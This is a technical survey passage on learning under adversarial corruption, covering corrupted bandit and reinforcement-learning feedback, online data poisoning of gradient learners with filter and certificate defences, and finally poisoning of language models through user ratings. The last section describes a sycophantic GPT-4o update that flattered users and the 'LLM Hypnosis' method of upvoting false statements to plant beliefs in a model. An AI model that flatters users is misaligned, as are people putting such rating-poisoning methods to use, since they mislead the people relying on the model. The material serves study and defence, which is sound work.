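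In reinforcement learning, an adversary can corrupt transitions as well as rewards, so that an action leads to the wrong state. For environments with a separate table entry for each state and action, Wei and colleagues obtain a bound of order

min{1/Δ, √T} + C

where T counts episodes and Δ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. For environments that are linear in their features, they give one method with regret of order √T + C that is too slow to compute in practice, and an efficient one with √((1 + C)T). Over a million episodes with C = 1,000, these come to about 2,000 and 32,000, ignoring all other factors.

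Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, also reach √T + C, for learners that estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. These learners use maximum likelihood, choosing the probabilities that make the observed transitions most likely. They give less weight to observations about which the model is still very uncertain, because a false transition there could distort the model most.

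The bound again depends on which environment regret is measured in. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) summarises earlier results that bound regret in the original environment by √T plus the total corruption in losses and transitions, with a matching lower bound. Measuring regret in the corrupted environment removes the loss term but not the transition term. Both bounds therefore grow linearly in T if an adversary corrupts transitions in a fixed share of episodes.

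For corrupted losses, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound with the same square root as Tsallis-INF's. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on C, the regret is of order U + √(UC), where

U = H²S⁴A ln² T/Δ

for H steps per episode, S states, A actions and a smallest gap of Δ. With ten steps, 20 states, five actions and a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constants, U falls below the largest possible loss only after about 50 billion episodes.

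## Which defences work against an adversary that sees the choice first?

Random choices protect layered elimination, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF only while the adversary can't see each choice before corrupting the feedback. For example, if an adversary has erased all of restaurant A's bookings during BARBAR's first three epochs, A gets about 6% of the rounds in the fourth. To keep erasing A's bookings through that epoch, a weak adversary, which can't see the choice first, needs about 490,000 units of corruption, while a strong one, which can, needs about 31,000.

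The simplest defence that still works when a strong adversary knows the learner's choice is to widen the confidence interval of an arm with N ratings by C/N. Lykouris and colleagues considered this defence before they turned to layers.

### Widening the confidence intervals

Wang and colleagues show that the wider intervals withstand a strong adversary, because C units can't shift an average by more than C/N even if the adversary acts last. Arm elimination now drops an arm when its average falls below the highest average by more than

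2 × (√(ln(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N)

The first term accounts for chance and the second for corruption. If the true corruption is at most C, the learner never drops the best arm, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose restaurant A has a mean rating of 0.7 and B a mean rating of 0.5, a gap of 0.2. If T is a million and δ is 0.05, the logarithm is 18.2. The table ignores random variation in the ratings. The last column shows how many bookings at A an adversary would have to erase, starting from the first round, to make the learner drop A instead of B.

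| C that the learner plans for | Showings of each before it drops B | Loss if nobody attacks | Erased bookings that make it drop A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 | 364 | 204 |
| 100 | 3,540 | 707 | 642 |
| 1,000 | 15,300 | 3,050 | 3,660 |
| 10,000 | 114,000 | 22,900 | 30,500 |

If an adversary uses 100 units to narrow the gap against a learner that planned for 100, the learner drops B after about 4,300 showings and the loss rises from 707 to about 860.

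When the corruption budget C is large, the learner must show an arm with gap Δ about 2C/Δ times before dropping it. Each showing adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about 2C in total, however small its gap. The original analysis by Lykouris and colleagues allowed regret of order C/Δ per arm, which is far higher for small gaps. Wang and colleagues' tighter analysis gives regret of order Σ ln T/Δ + KC, which matches the lower bound for strong adversaries.

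If the true budget is larger than the one the learner planned for, the guarantee no longer applies. There is some slack, since an adversary must erase about 640 bookings to fool a learner that planned for 100 (last column). With that many erased, the learner drops A after about 920 showings. Elimination is permanent, so it shows B to everyone else and loses about 200,000 bookings.

### When the learner doesn't know C

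The learner can plan for a corruption budget of √(T/K), which is 707 for two restaurants and a million rounds. This keeps regret at order √(KT) if the actual budget is no larger, and gives no protection otherwise. The learner is equally cautious whether or not anyone attacks, so on honest data with a gap of 0.2, it loses about 2,340 bookings before it drops B.

Wang and colleagues' first alternative divides the run into phases that double in length. In each phase, the learner uses only that phase's rewards and plans for a budget that shrinks in later phases. With two restaurants and a million rounds, it plans for 707 in each of the first nine phases, then for 512, 256, 128, 64 and so on. On honest data, the learner drops B at the end of the thirteenth phase, after showing it about 8,200 times and losing about 1,640.

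The learner plans for almost no corruption in the late phases, so an adversary can save its budget and make the learner drop A in one of them. But once the planned budget is below C, each restaurant gets at least T/(4C) ratings per phase, and C units of corruption can shift the average of that many ratings by at most 4C²/T. The learner can therefore drop A only in favour of a restaurant that is nearly as good. A loss of 4C²/T per round over up to T rounds is of order C². The full bound is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms.

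The second method runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination algorithm, tuned to corruption budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses a model selection algorithm to find the copy with the highest reward. The layers of Lykouris and colleagues relied on the random draw to dilute the corruption, but here the copy tuned to a budget between C and 2C can withstand all of it alone. Each copy also stops eliminating arms after a set number of plays and spreads its remaining rounds over the arms that are left. The resulting regret is of order √(KT(ln T + C)), in which C appears only under the square root.

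The bound depends on the selection algorithm. EXP3.P, a variant of EXP3, gives an expected regret of order √(KC) × T^(2/3), and CORRAL, a method for choosing among bandit algorithms, gives KC√T. The table compares the methods for two restaurants and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| C | Phases | Selection with EXP3.P | Selection with CORRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 44,700 | 20,000 |
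| 100 | 21,400 | 141,000 | 200,000 |
| 300 | 181,000 | 245,000 | 600,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 1 million | 447,000 | Over 1 million |

Phases are better for small budgets and EXP3.P is better for large ones. The crossover is at a budget of about T^(4/9) if K is ignored, and at about 370 in this example. EXP3.P's bound stays below a million until C reaches 5,000. CORRAL's bound is never the lowest of the three.

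Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on ten arms over 200,000 rounds, using Jun and colleagues' attack with budgets of up to 9,000. Fast and slow elimination did poorly under attack even though it was given C, while regret with the widened intervals grew more slowly than T. Among the learners that weren't given C, only those with model selection had regret that grew more slowly than T at a budget of 9,000. The theory doesn't explain this result, because even the EXP3.P bound at that budget is about a million, five times the number of rounds. An attack tailored to these learners might do more damage.

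### Linear bandits

When arms share features, an adversary can concentrate on an arm that the learner has rarely shown and use it to distort the predictions for all the others. The robust phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues prevents this by showing every arm that it learns from a minimum number of times. Each epoch has a size m, which doubles from one epoch to the next, and four steps:

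1. Choose at most M = 4d(ln ln d + 18) of the remaining arms, such that their rewards together give a good estimate of all d weights.
2. Show each chosen arm in proportion to how informative it is, but at least m/M times.
3. Average each arm's rewards from this epoch and estimate the weights from the averages.
4. Drop every arm whose predicted reward trails the best prediction by more than an allowance for noise plus 2CM√(8d)/m.

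If the learner knows C, the regret for k arms is of order √(dT ln k) + d^(3/2) C ln T, ignoring smaller factors. But the constants are large enough to be a serious obstacle. With ten features, M is about 750, and for C = 100 the corruption allowance is about 1.35 million divided by m. In a run of a million rounds, m stays below 500,000, so the allowance stays above about 2.7. Mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no arm can trail by more than 2, and the published algorithm would have no reason to drop any arm.

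If the learner plans for too small a budget, it can permanently drop the best arm, as in the ordinary bandit. When C is unknown, Bogunovic and colleagues also reduce the planned budget from one epoch to the next, which adds a term of order C². Their theorem covers budgets up to √T/(M ln T). With ten features and a million rounds, this limit is below 0.1, so the theorem doesn't cover even one completely false rating. Covering a budget of 100 would take about five trillion rounds.

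He and colleagues' algorithm drops no arms. It reduces the influence of observations about which the learner is still uncertain, because a false reward does most damage there. In the form that Kim and colleagues restate, an observation of an arm with features x has

weight = min{1, α/u}, where u = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

V is a matrix that records how much the learner has observed in each direction. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by weight × xxᵀ with each observation. If the arms are unrelated, u is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total weight of the arm's past ratings. The constant α is of order √d/C.

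With two unrelated restaurants, C = 100 and V starting as the identity, α is about 0.014, so the first rating of A counts for 1.4% of a normal one. The learner doesn't need to identify false ratings to set this weight, which rises as ratings accumulate and reaches 1 after about 9,900 of them.

A false reward of size c adds at most weight × c × u to the error in the estimated weights, and the formula keeps this below αc. All the corruption together therefore adds at most αC. The choice of α makes this bound √d, which is about as large as the ordinary statistical error, so the learner can allow for corruption by widening its confidence region by a constant factor.

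The other effect is slower learning. Over the whole run, the sum of weight × u² is at most of order d, ignoring logarithms. In a round with reduced weight, weight × u² equals αu, so the values of u in these rounds add up to at most d/α, or √d × C. Each such round loses at most of order √d × u, so together they lose at most of order dC. Adding the usual d√T gives a total that matches the lower bound. Unlike elimination, the method also works when the available arms change from round to round.

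Its weakness is again that the corruption may be underestimated. If the true corruption is ten times the planned amount, the error can reach 10√d, while the learner's confidence region allows for only √d. The true weights may then lie outside that region, and the learner may settle on an inferior arm.

### Clicks, extreme rewards and changing rewards

Kim and colleagues extend the weighting to generalized linear bandits. Their method also handles reports of differing precision. A click rate measured over 100 views would normally have 100 times the influence of a single view, but an adversary may find it just as easy to falsify. The algorithm therefore gives a rate measured over n views an influence of

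min{n, α/u}

where u now also reflects the slope of the click-probability curve. A large sample counts fully only once the learner knows enough about that arm.

The regret bound includes a corruption term of order dκC, where κ is 1 divided by the curve's smallest slope. Kim and colleagues give an example in which their algorithm loses on the order of κC. One advert gets a click half the time and the other almost never. The adversary erases the bad advert's rare clicks, and the resulting zeros push the estimate towards the flat end of the curve. Observations there add little to the learner's certainty, so it keeps trying the bad advert in case it is good. If the bad advert's click probability is 1%, κ is about 100, and a budget of 100 lets the adversary erase every click over about 10,000 showings.

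Most of these guarantees also assume that honest rewards rarely stray far from their means. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow noise so extreme that its variance is infinite. They require only that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) be finite, for some ε between 0 and 1. Their learner uses the Huber loss, which squares small prediction errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so that a single extreme reward has limited influence. It also scales down errors for uncertain arms, much as He and colleagues do. With known C, the regret is of order

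d × T^(1/(1+ε)) + d × T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) × C

If ε is 1, this bound is the familiar d√T + dC. If ε is ½, the factor in front of C grows like T^(1/6), so over a million rounds each unit of corruption can add ten times as much regret. Tani and Futami also report regret that grows more slowly than T for a learner that isn't given C. Because of the trade-off between honest regret and robustness, this can hold only up to some corruption budget that grows more slowly than T.

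If even the honest rewards follow no fixed pattern, the learner needs estimates like EXP3's. A strong adversary can magnify its effect on these estimates by waiting until the learner picks a rarely chosen arm. In Di and Gu's algorithm, each arm has a radius that never shrinks, and a false reward of size c can shift an arm's estimate by at most about 3c times that arm's radius, whichever arm the learner drew. The learner gives each arm a bonus of at least 3C times its radius, which cancels the largest possible shift. Yang and colleagues' bonus for arms that the learner is becoming less likely to choose serves the same purpose.

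For K arms, Di and Gu's algorithm has regret of order √(dT ln K) + dC. For a continuous set of arms, its regret is of order d√T + dC, compared with the previous best of √(d³T) + dC. With ten features (d) and a million rounds (T), this reduces the first term from about 31,600 to 10,000. But the continuous version is impractical to compute because it replaces the set of arms with a grid whose size grows exponentially in d. In either version, if the learner sets the corruption budget C too low, the exploration bonus is too small to offset the error caused by corruption.

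For Lipschitz bandits, such as those with a continuous range of prices, Kang and colleagues use model selection to turn a method that requires the value of C into one that doesn't.

The table compares the bounds for linear models when the learner knows C. The last column gives the corruption term for ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Defence | Honest rewards | Order of the bound | Corruption term |
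|---|---|---|---|
| Robust phased elimination (Bogunovic and colleagues) | Linear, fixed set of k arms | √(dT ln k) + d^(3/2) C | 3,200 |
| Weighting by uncertainty (He and colleagues) | Linear | d√T + dC | 1,000 |
| Weighting with a curve (Kim and colleagues) | Clicks, with κ = 100 | d√T + dκC + d²κ | 100,000 |
| Huber loss (Tani and Futami) | Linear with extreme noise, ε = ½ | d × T^(2/3) + d × T^(1/6) × C | 10,000 |
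| Radii and bonuses (Di and Gu) | Linear, changing every round | √(dT ln K) + dC | 1,000 |

### Accepting a fixed loss or checking the rewards

All these bounds grow with C, and none of them helps if the adversary can corrupt a fixed share of all rewards. One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, Zuo proposes defences as well as attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, Zuo judges the defences by their competitive ratio, which compares the learner's total reward with the best possible total and suits cases where regret must grow in proportion to T. With a ratio of 0.95, a site whose best restaurant has a mean of 0.7 could still lose 35,000 bookings in a million rounds.

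Rangi and colleagues instead let the learner obtain the true reward in rounds of its choice, through a secure connection or an audit. Their simplest algorithm, Secure-ETC, checks every reward until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. It then chooses that arm in every remaining round and ignores all further feedback, so corrupting the unchecked rewards has no effect. The regret is of order Σ ln T/Δ, the same as without an attack, and the learner doesn't need to know C.

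With C = 0 and δ = 1/T, the elimination rule above needs about 2,900 checks per restaurant when the gap is 0.2. Over a million rounds, that makes 5,800 checks and a loss of about 580 bookings. The number of checks grows like log T, and Rangi and colleagues prove that no learner can restore logarithmic regret with checks of a lower order. The number also grows like 1/Δ², so a gap of 0.02 requires about 580,000 checks in total. Secure-ETC also has a small probability of exploring until the run ends, so Rangi and colleagues offer a version of UCB that mixes checked exploration with normal use.

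A site that can make only a fixed number of checks, B, can't recover fully from an adversary with no limit on corruption. In the worst case its regret is at least on the order of T√(K/B), which for two restaurants and 10,000 checks is about 14,000. The gap in that worst case is too small for B checks to detect, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. If each check counts as much as a lost booking, the total of checks and regret is at least on the order of T^(2/3).

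When both sides have limited budgets, Rangi and colleagues combine checks with BARBAR. The learner keeps each arm's estimate close to its checked average, and against a weak adversary its regret from corruption is at most of order

K × min{C, T/√(B/K)}

up to logarithms. In the same example, the checks would improve on BARBAR once C exceeded about 14,000. But the logarithms multiply this threshold by about 32 if the bound may fail with probability 10%, which raises it to about 460,000. A similar method works against a strong adversary if the learner knows C. Rangi and colleagues leave open whether a limited number of checks can help as much when C is unknown.

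With checking, the learner doesn't have to know C, provided it has a source that the adversary can't reach. If an attacker could falsify the audits too, erasing about 325 bookings at A would make Secure-ETC choose B, and the algorithm would use no later rewards.

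## How does a poisoned data stream move a model trained by gradient steps?

False feedback can stop a bandit learner from collecting the data that would correct its mistake. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because it receives every email that arrives, whatever it has learned so far. False examples can harm it only by moving its weights, and for some common models a simple bound limits how far each one can move them.

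Suppose the filter describes each email by a list of features x, such as how often certain words occur, and gives each feature a weight. It treats the email as spam if the weighted sum θ·x is positive. The user then supplies a label y, which is 1 for spam and −1 for a genuine email, and the filter updates its weights by online gradient descent:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the loss

The loss measures how badly the filter did on this email, the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−yθ·x)), the update becomes

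new θ = θ + η × yx/(1 + exp(yθ·x))

The weights move most when the filter was confidently wrong and very little when it was confidently right. If x has length at most 1, the gradient also has length at most 1.

### The most that one false example can do

If two copies of the filter start with the same weights, and one receives the clean stream while the other receives the same stream with some examples replaced, their weights can drift apart. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) bounded this drift to show that a trained model doesn't depend much on any single example. The same argument also bounds the effect of a poisoning attack.

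In most rounds, both copies receive the same clean example. For a filter with a single weight, let D be the difference between the two copies. If the loss is convex, the copy with the higher weight also has the higher gradient, so its weight falls further (or rises less). This moves the copies closer together, unless the step is so large that they overshoot. If the loss is also smooth, meaning the gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the weight, the new difference lies between D and D − ηβD, where η is the step size. The difference therefore doesn't grow in size if η is at most 2/β. Hardt and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of weights. For the logistic loss with feature vectors of length 1, β is ¼, so any step size up to 8 is small enough.

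In a round with a replaced example, the two copies take different steps. Neither step is longer than η times the gradient bound G, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. After m replacements,

distance between the two runs ≤ 2ηGm

With a step size of 0.05 and a gradient bound of 1, each replaced example shifts the weights by at most 0.1, so moving them by 2 takes at least 20 replacements. Each inserted example adds one step of at most 0.05, so the same move takes at least 40 insertions.

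A real attack needs more than that, because each of the attacker's examples changes the filter less as its predictions get closer to the attacker's labels. Suppose the filter's only weight is −1 and the attacker wants it to be 1. Each extra example with x = 1 and y = 1 raises the weight, by 0.037 at first and by only 0.013 near the end, so the attacker needs about 87 examples. With a constant step size, that number is the same whether the filter has already trained on a hundred emails or a million, whereas an attacker who starts late needs far more corruption to mislead UCB.

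The limit doesn't extend to neural networks because their loss isn't convex. In these models, a clean step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.05 and β = 1, a hundred clean steps could magnify the effect of one false example by up to about 130 times.

### What a shrinking step size does

Many learners reduce the step size over time, which limits the effect of late corruption. If the step size in round t is 1/√t, a replacement in round 10,000 moves the weights by at most 0.02, and an attacker who starts then needs at least about 100 replacements to move them by 2. With a step size of 1/t, the attacker needs at least about 17,200.

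The clean examples that arrive later take smaller steps too, so they may be too weak to undo early corruption. The simplest case is a learner that estimates an average rating by moving its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new rating z:

new estimate = (1 − η) × estimate + η × z

This is gradient descent on half the squared error. The table shows how much weight the first and last of 10,000 ratings have in the final estimate.

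| Step size in round t | Weight of the first rating | Weight of the last rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Practically 0 | 0.05 |
| 1/√t | Practically 0 | 0.01 |
| 1/t | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1/(2t) | 0.0056 | 0.00005 |

With the first two schedules, an attacker who wants to distort the final estimate should attack late. With 1/t, the estimate is the plain average, so timing doesn't matter. With 1/(2t), the first rating counts over a hundred times as much as the last. Early false losses likewise counted more than late ones in the version of Hedge that multiplied its old weights.

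An attacker who keeps corrupting ratings can maintain an error in the estimate but cannot increase it without limit. With a constant step size of 0.05, 14 clean ratings remove about half of any such error. If the attacker raises 5% of all ratings by 2, the estimate ends up about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 too high on average, however long the attack lasts.

### Attacking the final model or every model

Early experiments on this problem, from 2018 and 2019, used linear classifiers and clustering on small data sets. Their success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on their attack models.

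Wang and Chaudhuri call an attacker semi-online if it cares only about the final model, and fully online if it wants to do as much damage as possible across all the models produced along the way. In both cases, the attacker knows the whole stream and can change up to K examples, but must keep every feature between −1 and 1.

The attacker works backwards through the updates to calculate how a small change to each example would affect the attack's goal, then changes the examples step by step in the most damaging direction. Trying every set of K positions would take too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri compare three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly changes whichever example currently has the most influence. The interval attack looks for the best block of K consecutive examples. The teach-and-reinforce attack changes a block at the start and spreads the remaining changes evenly over the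 rest of the stream.

They tested these attacks on streams of 400 examples from four data sets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. The incremental and interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and teach-and-reinforce did the most damage over the whole run. On every data set except a simple artificial one, the attacks beat both label flipping and an attack designed for fixed training sets.

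The attacks chose positions that fit the table above. Against the final model, the incremental and interval attacks changed examples near the end when the step size was constant or shrank like 1/√t, and near the start when it shrank like 1/t. Learners with the 1/t schedule were also the most vulnerable, probably because their models depend heavily on a few early examples. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the models from the second half of the run so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of examples, but they didn't test this defence.

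### The attacker as a controller

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Zhang and colleagues, drops the assumption that the attacker knows future data and treats the attack as a control problem. In each round, the attacker sees the current model and the next example, then decides how to alter that example. Each round adds one penalty for the size of the alteration and another for the model's distance from the target. The attacker tries to minimise the total, with later penalties discounted by 1% per round.

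The attacker can't calculate the best plan without knowing the distribution the data come from, so it uses the examples seen so far to simulate future ones. It plans a sequence of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives, a method called model predictive control. A second version of the attack uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the alterations.

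In one test, the learner had to find the centres of two clusters of points, at −1 and 1. Its estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to move them outwards to −3 and 3. The table gives the attacker's total cost over 500 rounds.

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3,643 |
| Greedy: minimises the current round's cost | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
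| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

Not knowing the future raised the cost by less than 1%. The two control methods made large changes early to push the estimates to the target, then small ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker never made those large early changes. A greedy attacker that put more weight on moving the model might have come closer, as the results in *Attacks on Online Learners* suggest.

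Zhang and colleagues also ran ten tests on real data. The planning attack matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven tests where it could look 80 rounds ahead. In the other three, limited computing time let it look only 20 rounds ahead, and it did worse than reinforcement learning. The time limit was 24 hours for 300 rounds, so the method was far too slow for a fast stream.

They also prove that if the attacker's estimate of the data distribution is off by a total of e, its extra cost is at most 9,900e times the largest possible cost in one round. This bound is loose. The discounted total cost can never exceed 100 times that one-round maximum, so the bound is informative only when e is below about 0.01.

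### Filtering out suspicious examples

A learner can filter out examples that look wrong. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) study four such filters for logistic regression, against an attacker who knows the filter and can insert examples.

Every logistic update adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights, where x is the example's feature vector and y is its label, +1 or −1. A filter on the examples therefore limits the directions in which an attacker can push the model. If the filter accepts arbitrarily small examples for which yx points from the current weights to the target, the attacker can move the model straight to the target, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The attacker cannot reach the target with any number of examples if yx points away from it for every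 example the filter accepts.

| Defence | Accepts an example if | Rapid poisoning is possible if | The target is out of reach if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Its features are no longer than R | Always | Never |
| Trusted labels | An annotator has supplied the label | Correctly labelled examples of every small size point to the target | All correctly labelled examples point away from it |
| Distance to centroid | It is close to the average example of its class | The permitted distance exceeds the length of either class average | The distance is small and both averages point away from the target |
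| Slab | It is close to its class average along the line between the two averages | Either class's slab contains the origin | Neither slab contains the origin and the target lies against the direction of that line |

Suppose the average spam email has features (1, 0) and the average genuine email has (−1, 0). A Slab filter might accept spam only if its first feature is between 0.5 and 1.5, and genuine emails only if it is between −1.5 and −0.5. Every accepted example then raises the first weight, so the attacker can't lower that weight. The filter doesn't restrict the second feature, so the attacker can still push the second weight either way.

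In their experiments, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the hardest target, a model with all the clean model's weights reversed. The attacker added 80 to 200 examples to the end of streams of 400 to 10,000. With loose filters, the attacker could usually reverse the model almost completely. The slab filter was the strongest defence, and on some settings it kept the attacker from reaching the target while accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples. The distance filter probably did worse because clean examples with many features can be far from their class average in ways unrelated to the class. Both filters need clean data to calculate the averages.

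A fully online attacker also has to compete with the clean examples that keep arriving. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases, both with one false example for every ten clean ones and a filter that only limits length. In the first, the only feature always reveals the label. The attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples, because a single clean example repairs the damage from a false one.

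In the second case, there are 10,000 features and each clean example has only one of them. The attacker spreads each false example over 1,000 features. Each false example then lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, while a clean example raises it by at most about 0.52. One false example therefore outweighs about 30 clean ones, and the attacker can make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 99%.

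Tests on real data followed the same pattern. With 10% false examples, the error rate was lowest for a medical data set with nine features and highest for a set of film reviews with 100 features. On the reviews, the model made more errors than there were false examples when the filter was weak. The best results mostly came from filters that accepted 70% or 90% of clean examples, since stricter filters slowed learning.

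### Certificates against an attacker that adapts

A filter that defeats every known attack may fail against a new one, but a certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm from any attack the threat model permits. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) seeks worst-case guarantees against an attacker who knows the model's architecture, starting weights, data and settings. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) deal with an attacker who also watches the model learn and chooses each false example in response.

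In this model, the attacker poisons each example with a fixed probability, such as 5%, choosing the false example from a permitted set. The certificate bounds the average loss over an unlimited number of rounds.

To calculate it, choose any function V of the model's weights. Let B be the largest value, over all possible models and all permitted false examples, of

current loss + expected V after the update − current V

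In every round, the current loss is then at most B plus the current V minus the expected next V. Summing this over T rounds cancels all the V terms except the first and the last. If V stays bounded, their contribution to the average shrinks to zero, so the average loss can't exceed B in the long run. An attacker can't get past this limit by adapting, because B already allows for the worst false example at every possible model.

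Any V gives a valid limit, and the task is to find one that makes B small. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for V, which makes the search a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

The method works well on the learner that estimates an average. Suppose the true mean is 0, clean ratings have variance 1, the step size is 0.05, and 5% of ratings are false and lie between −2 and 2. Then the best quadratic function is about 13.1 times the square of the estimate.

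| Attacker | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.026 |
| Always enters 2 | 0.039 |
| Enters 2 if the estimate is positive and −2 if it is negative | About 0.047 |
| Any attacker, according to the certificate | At most 0.052 |

The adaptive attacker does more damage than the fixed one, and the certificate is only about 10% above what it achieves.

Bose and colleagues also use certificates to design defences. Their defence for mean estimation adds random noise to each update, and they report that it greatly reduces the error under attack in 20 dimensions. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, because noise with a variance of 1 raises the certificate in the example from 0.052 to 0.083, and noise can't mislead an attacker who sees everything. The improvement may depend on the particular attacker in their simulation.

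For classification, they certify linear models trained with the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − yθ·x}, plus a penalty on large weights. The displacement limit doesn't cover this loss because its gradient jumps where the loss reaches zero, and two copies of the model on either side of the jump can move apart even on a clean example. The certificate replaces some yes-or-no conditions with looser continuous ones, so it may overstate the possible harm. A wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a certificate of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 20%, but one above 1 guarantees nothing.

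The tests used pairs of classes from three image data sets, with 1% to 5% false examples. The step size and penalty were chosen using other pairs of classes, to imitate a learner that doesn't know its future data. Two kinds of gradient-based attack and one kind of label-flipping attack always caused less loss than the certificate's upper bound. The loss from the worst possible attack lies between the highest loss these attacks caused and that bound.

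In another experiment, Bose and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response and which developers use to train language models. The data came from HelpSteer, a collection of prompts and responses scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Bose and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each prompt and response into features, reduced these to 30 dimensions, and trained a linear model to predict the scores. Both the certificates and the attacks showed which step sizes and penalties left the model vulnerable. The experiment didn't include training a language model on the poisoned rewards.

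The guarantees therefore cover estimates of a mean and linear classifiers on fixed features, and Bose and colleagues outline an extension to more than two classes. The guarantees don't cover neural networks whose inner layers also learn from the stream. They assume that the clean data follow a known, unchanging distribution and that false examples arrive at random, so they don't apply to an attacker who can send a thousand false examples in a row. They also don't cover the damage done before the long-run average settles.

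### When the data are supposed to change

In continual learning, a model learns from a sequence of tasks whose data may legitimately differ. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses learners that fit each new task with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. It examines whether the model under attack still converges to the best one for the clean data.

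If an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and shifts their data in a consistent direction, no learner of this kind can guarantee convergence, even if each shift is small. The 0.1 error in the average rating, for example, doesn't shrink as more data arrive. A stronger penalty against moving would limit the attacker's influence, but it would also stop the model from following genuine changes. Random noise without a consistent direction is less harmful because it tends to average out, but it can still prevent convergence if its size grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

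Hu and Duan prove that defence is possible in two cases. If the attacker adds only noise of limited size, the learner can adjust its penalty to make the model less sensitive to the features that the noise affects most. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, the learner can detect and reject them. A large update could come from either a poisoned task or a clean task that repairs earlier damage, so their test compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them.

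## Can users' ratings steer a language model that learns from them?

Companies that run chatbots ask users to rate the answers and train later versions of the model partly on those ratings. A user can therefore add false ratings to the training data, much as a fake account can on a recommendation site. In experiments, a few hundred false ratings changed the behaviour of a small model, though much less in ordinary answers than in multiple-choice tests.

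### From a rating to the model's weights

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

probability that A is preferred to B = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response.

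As in a bandit problem, ratings exist only for responses the model gave. But a booking site's learner updates after every visitor, whereas a chatbot stays the same until its developer retrains it on a large batch of data. The developer can inspect the batch and test the new model before releasing it. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a rating on one answer can change its answers to other questions. Users also write the prompts, which gives an attacker some control over what the model says and therefore over which responses can be rated.

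### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

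Users were rating answers honestly, not attacking the model, and they sometimes preferred agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the shift came from the ratings alone. But it shows that ordinary ratings enter the training of a widely used model and that the checks before release can miss the result. OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. A false belief about one obscure subject would probably be harder to notice than a change of personality, because few test prompts would touch on it.

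### Teaching a small model something false

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far a user could deliberately steer a model. Their attacker can write prompts and rate the responses, but can't write the responses or change the training data in any other way.

An upvote can reinforce only what the model has said. The attacker therefore writes prompts that make the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one. The attack works best at even odds, because there is rarely anything to upvote if the model almost never makes the false statement, and an upvote changes little if it almost always does. With two possible responses, the average update per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the false one. This product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.05 when p is 5%. Prompts of this kind produced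 the false statement 43% of the time in GPT-5, 47% in Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% in Zephyr-7B.

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement, without the attacker's prompt. For comparison, they tested a privileged attacker who could write training examples directly.

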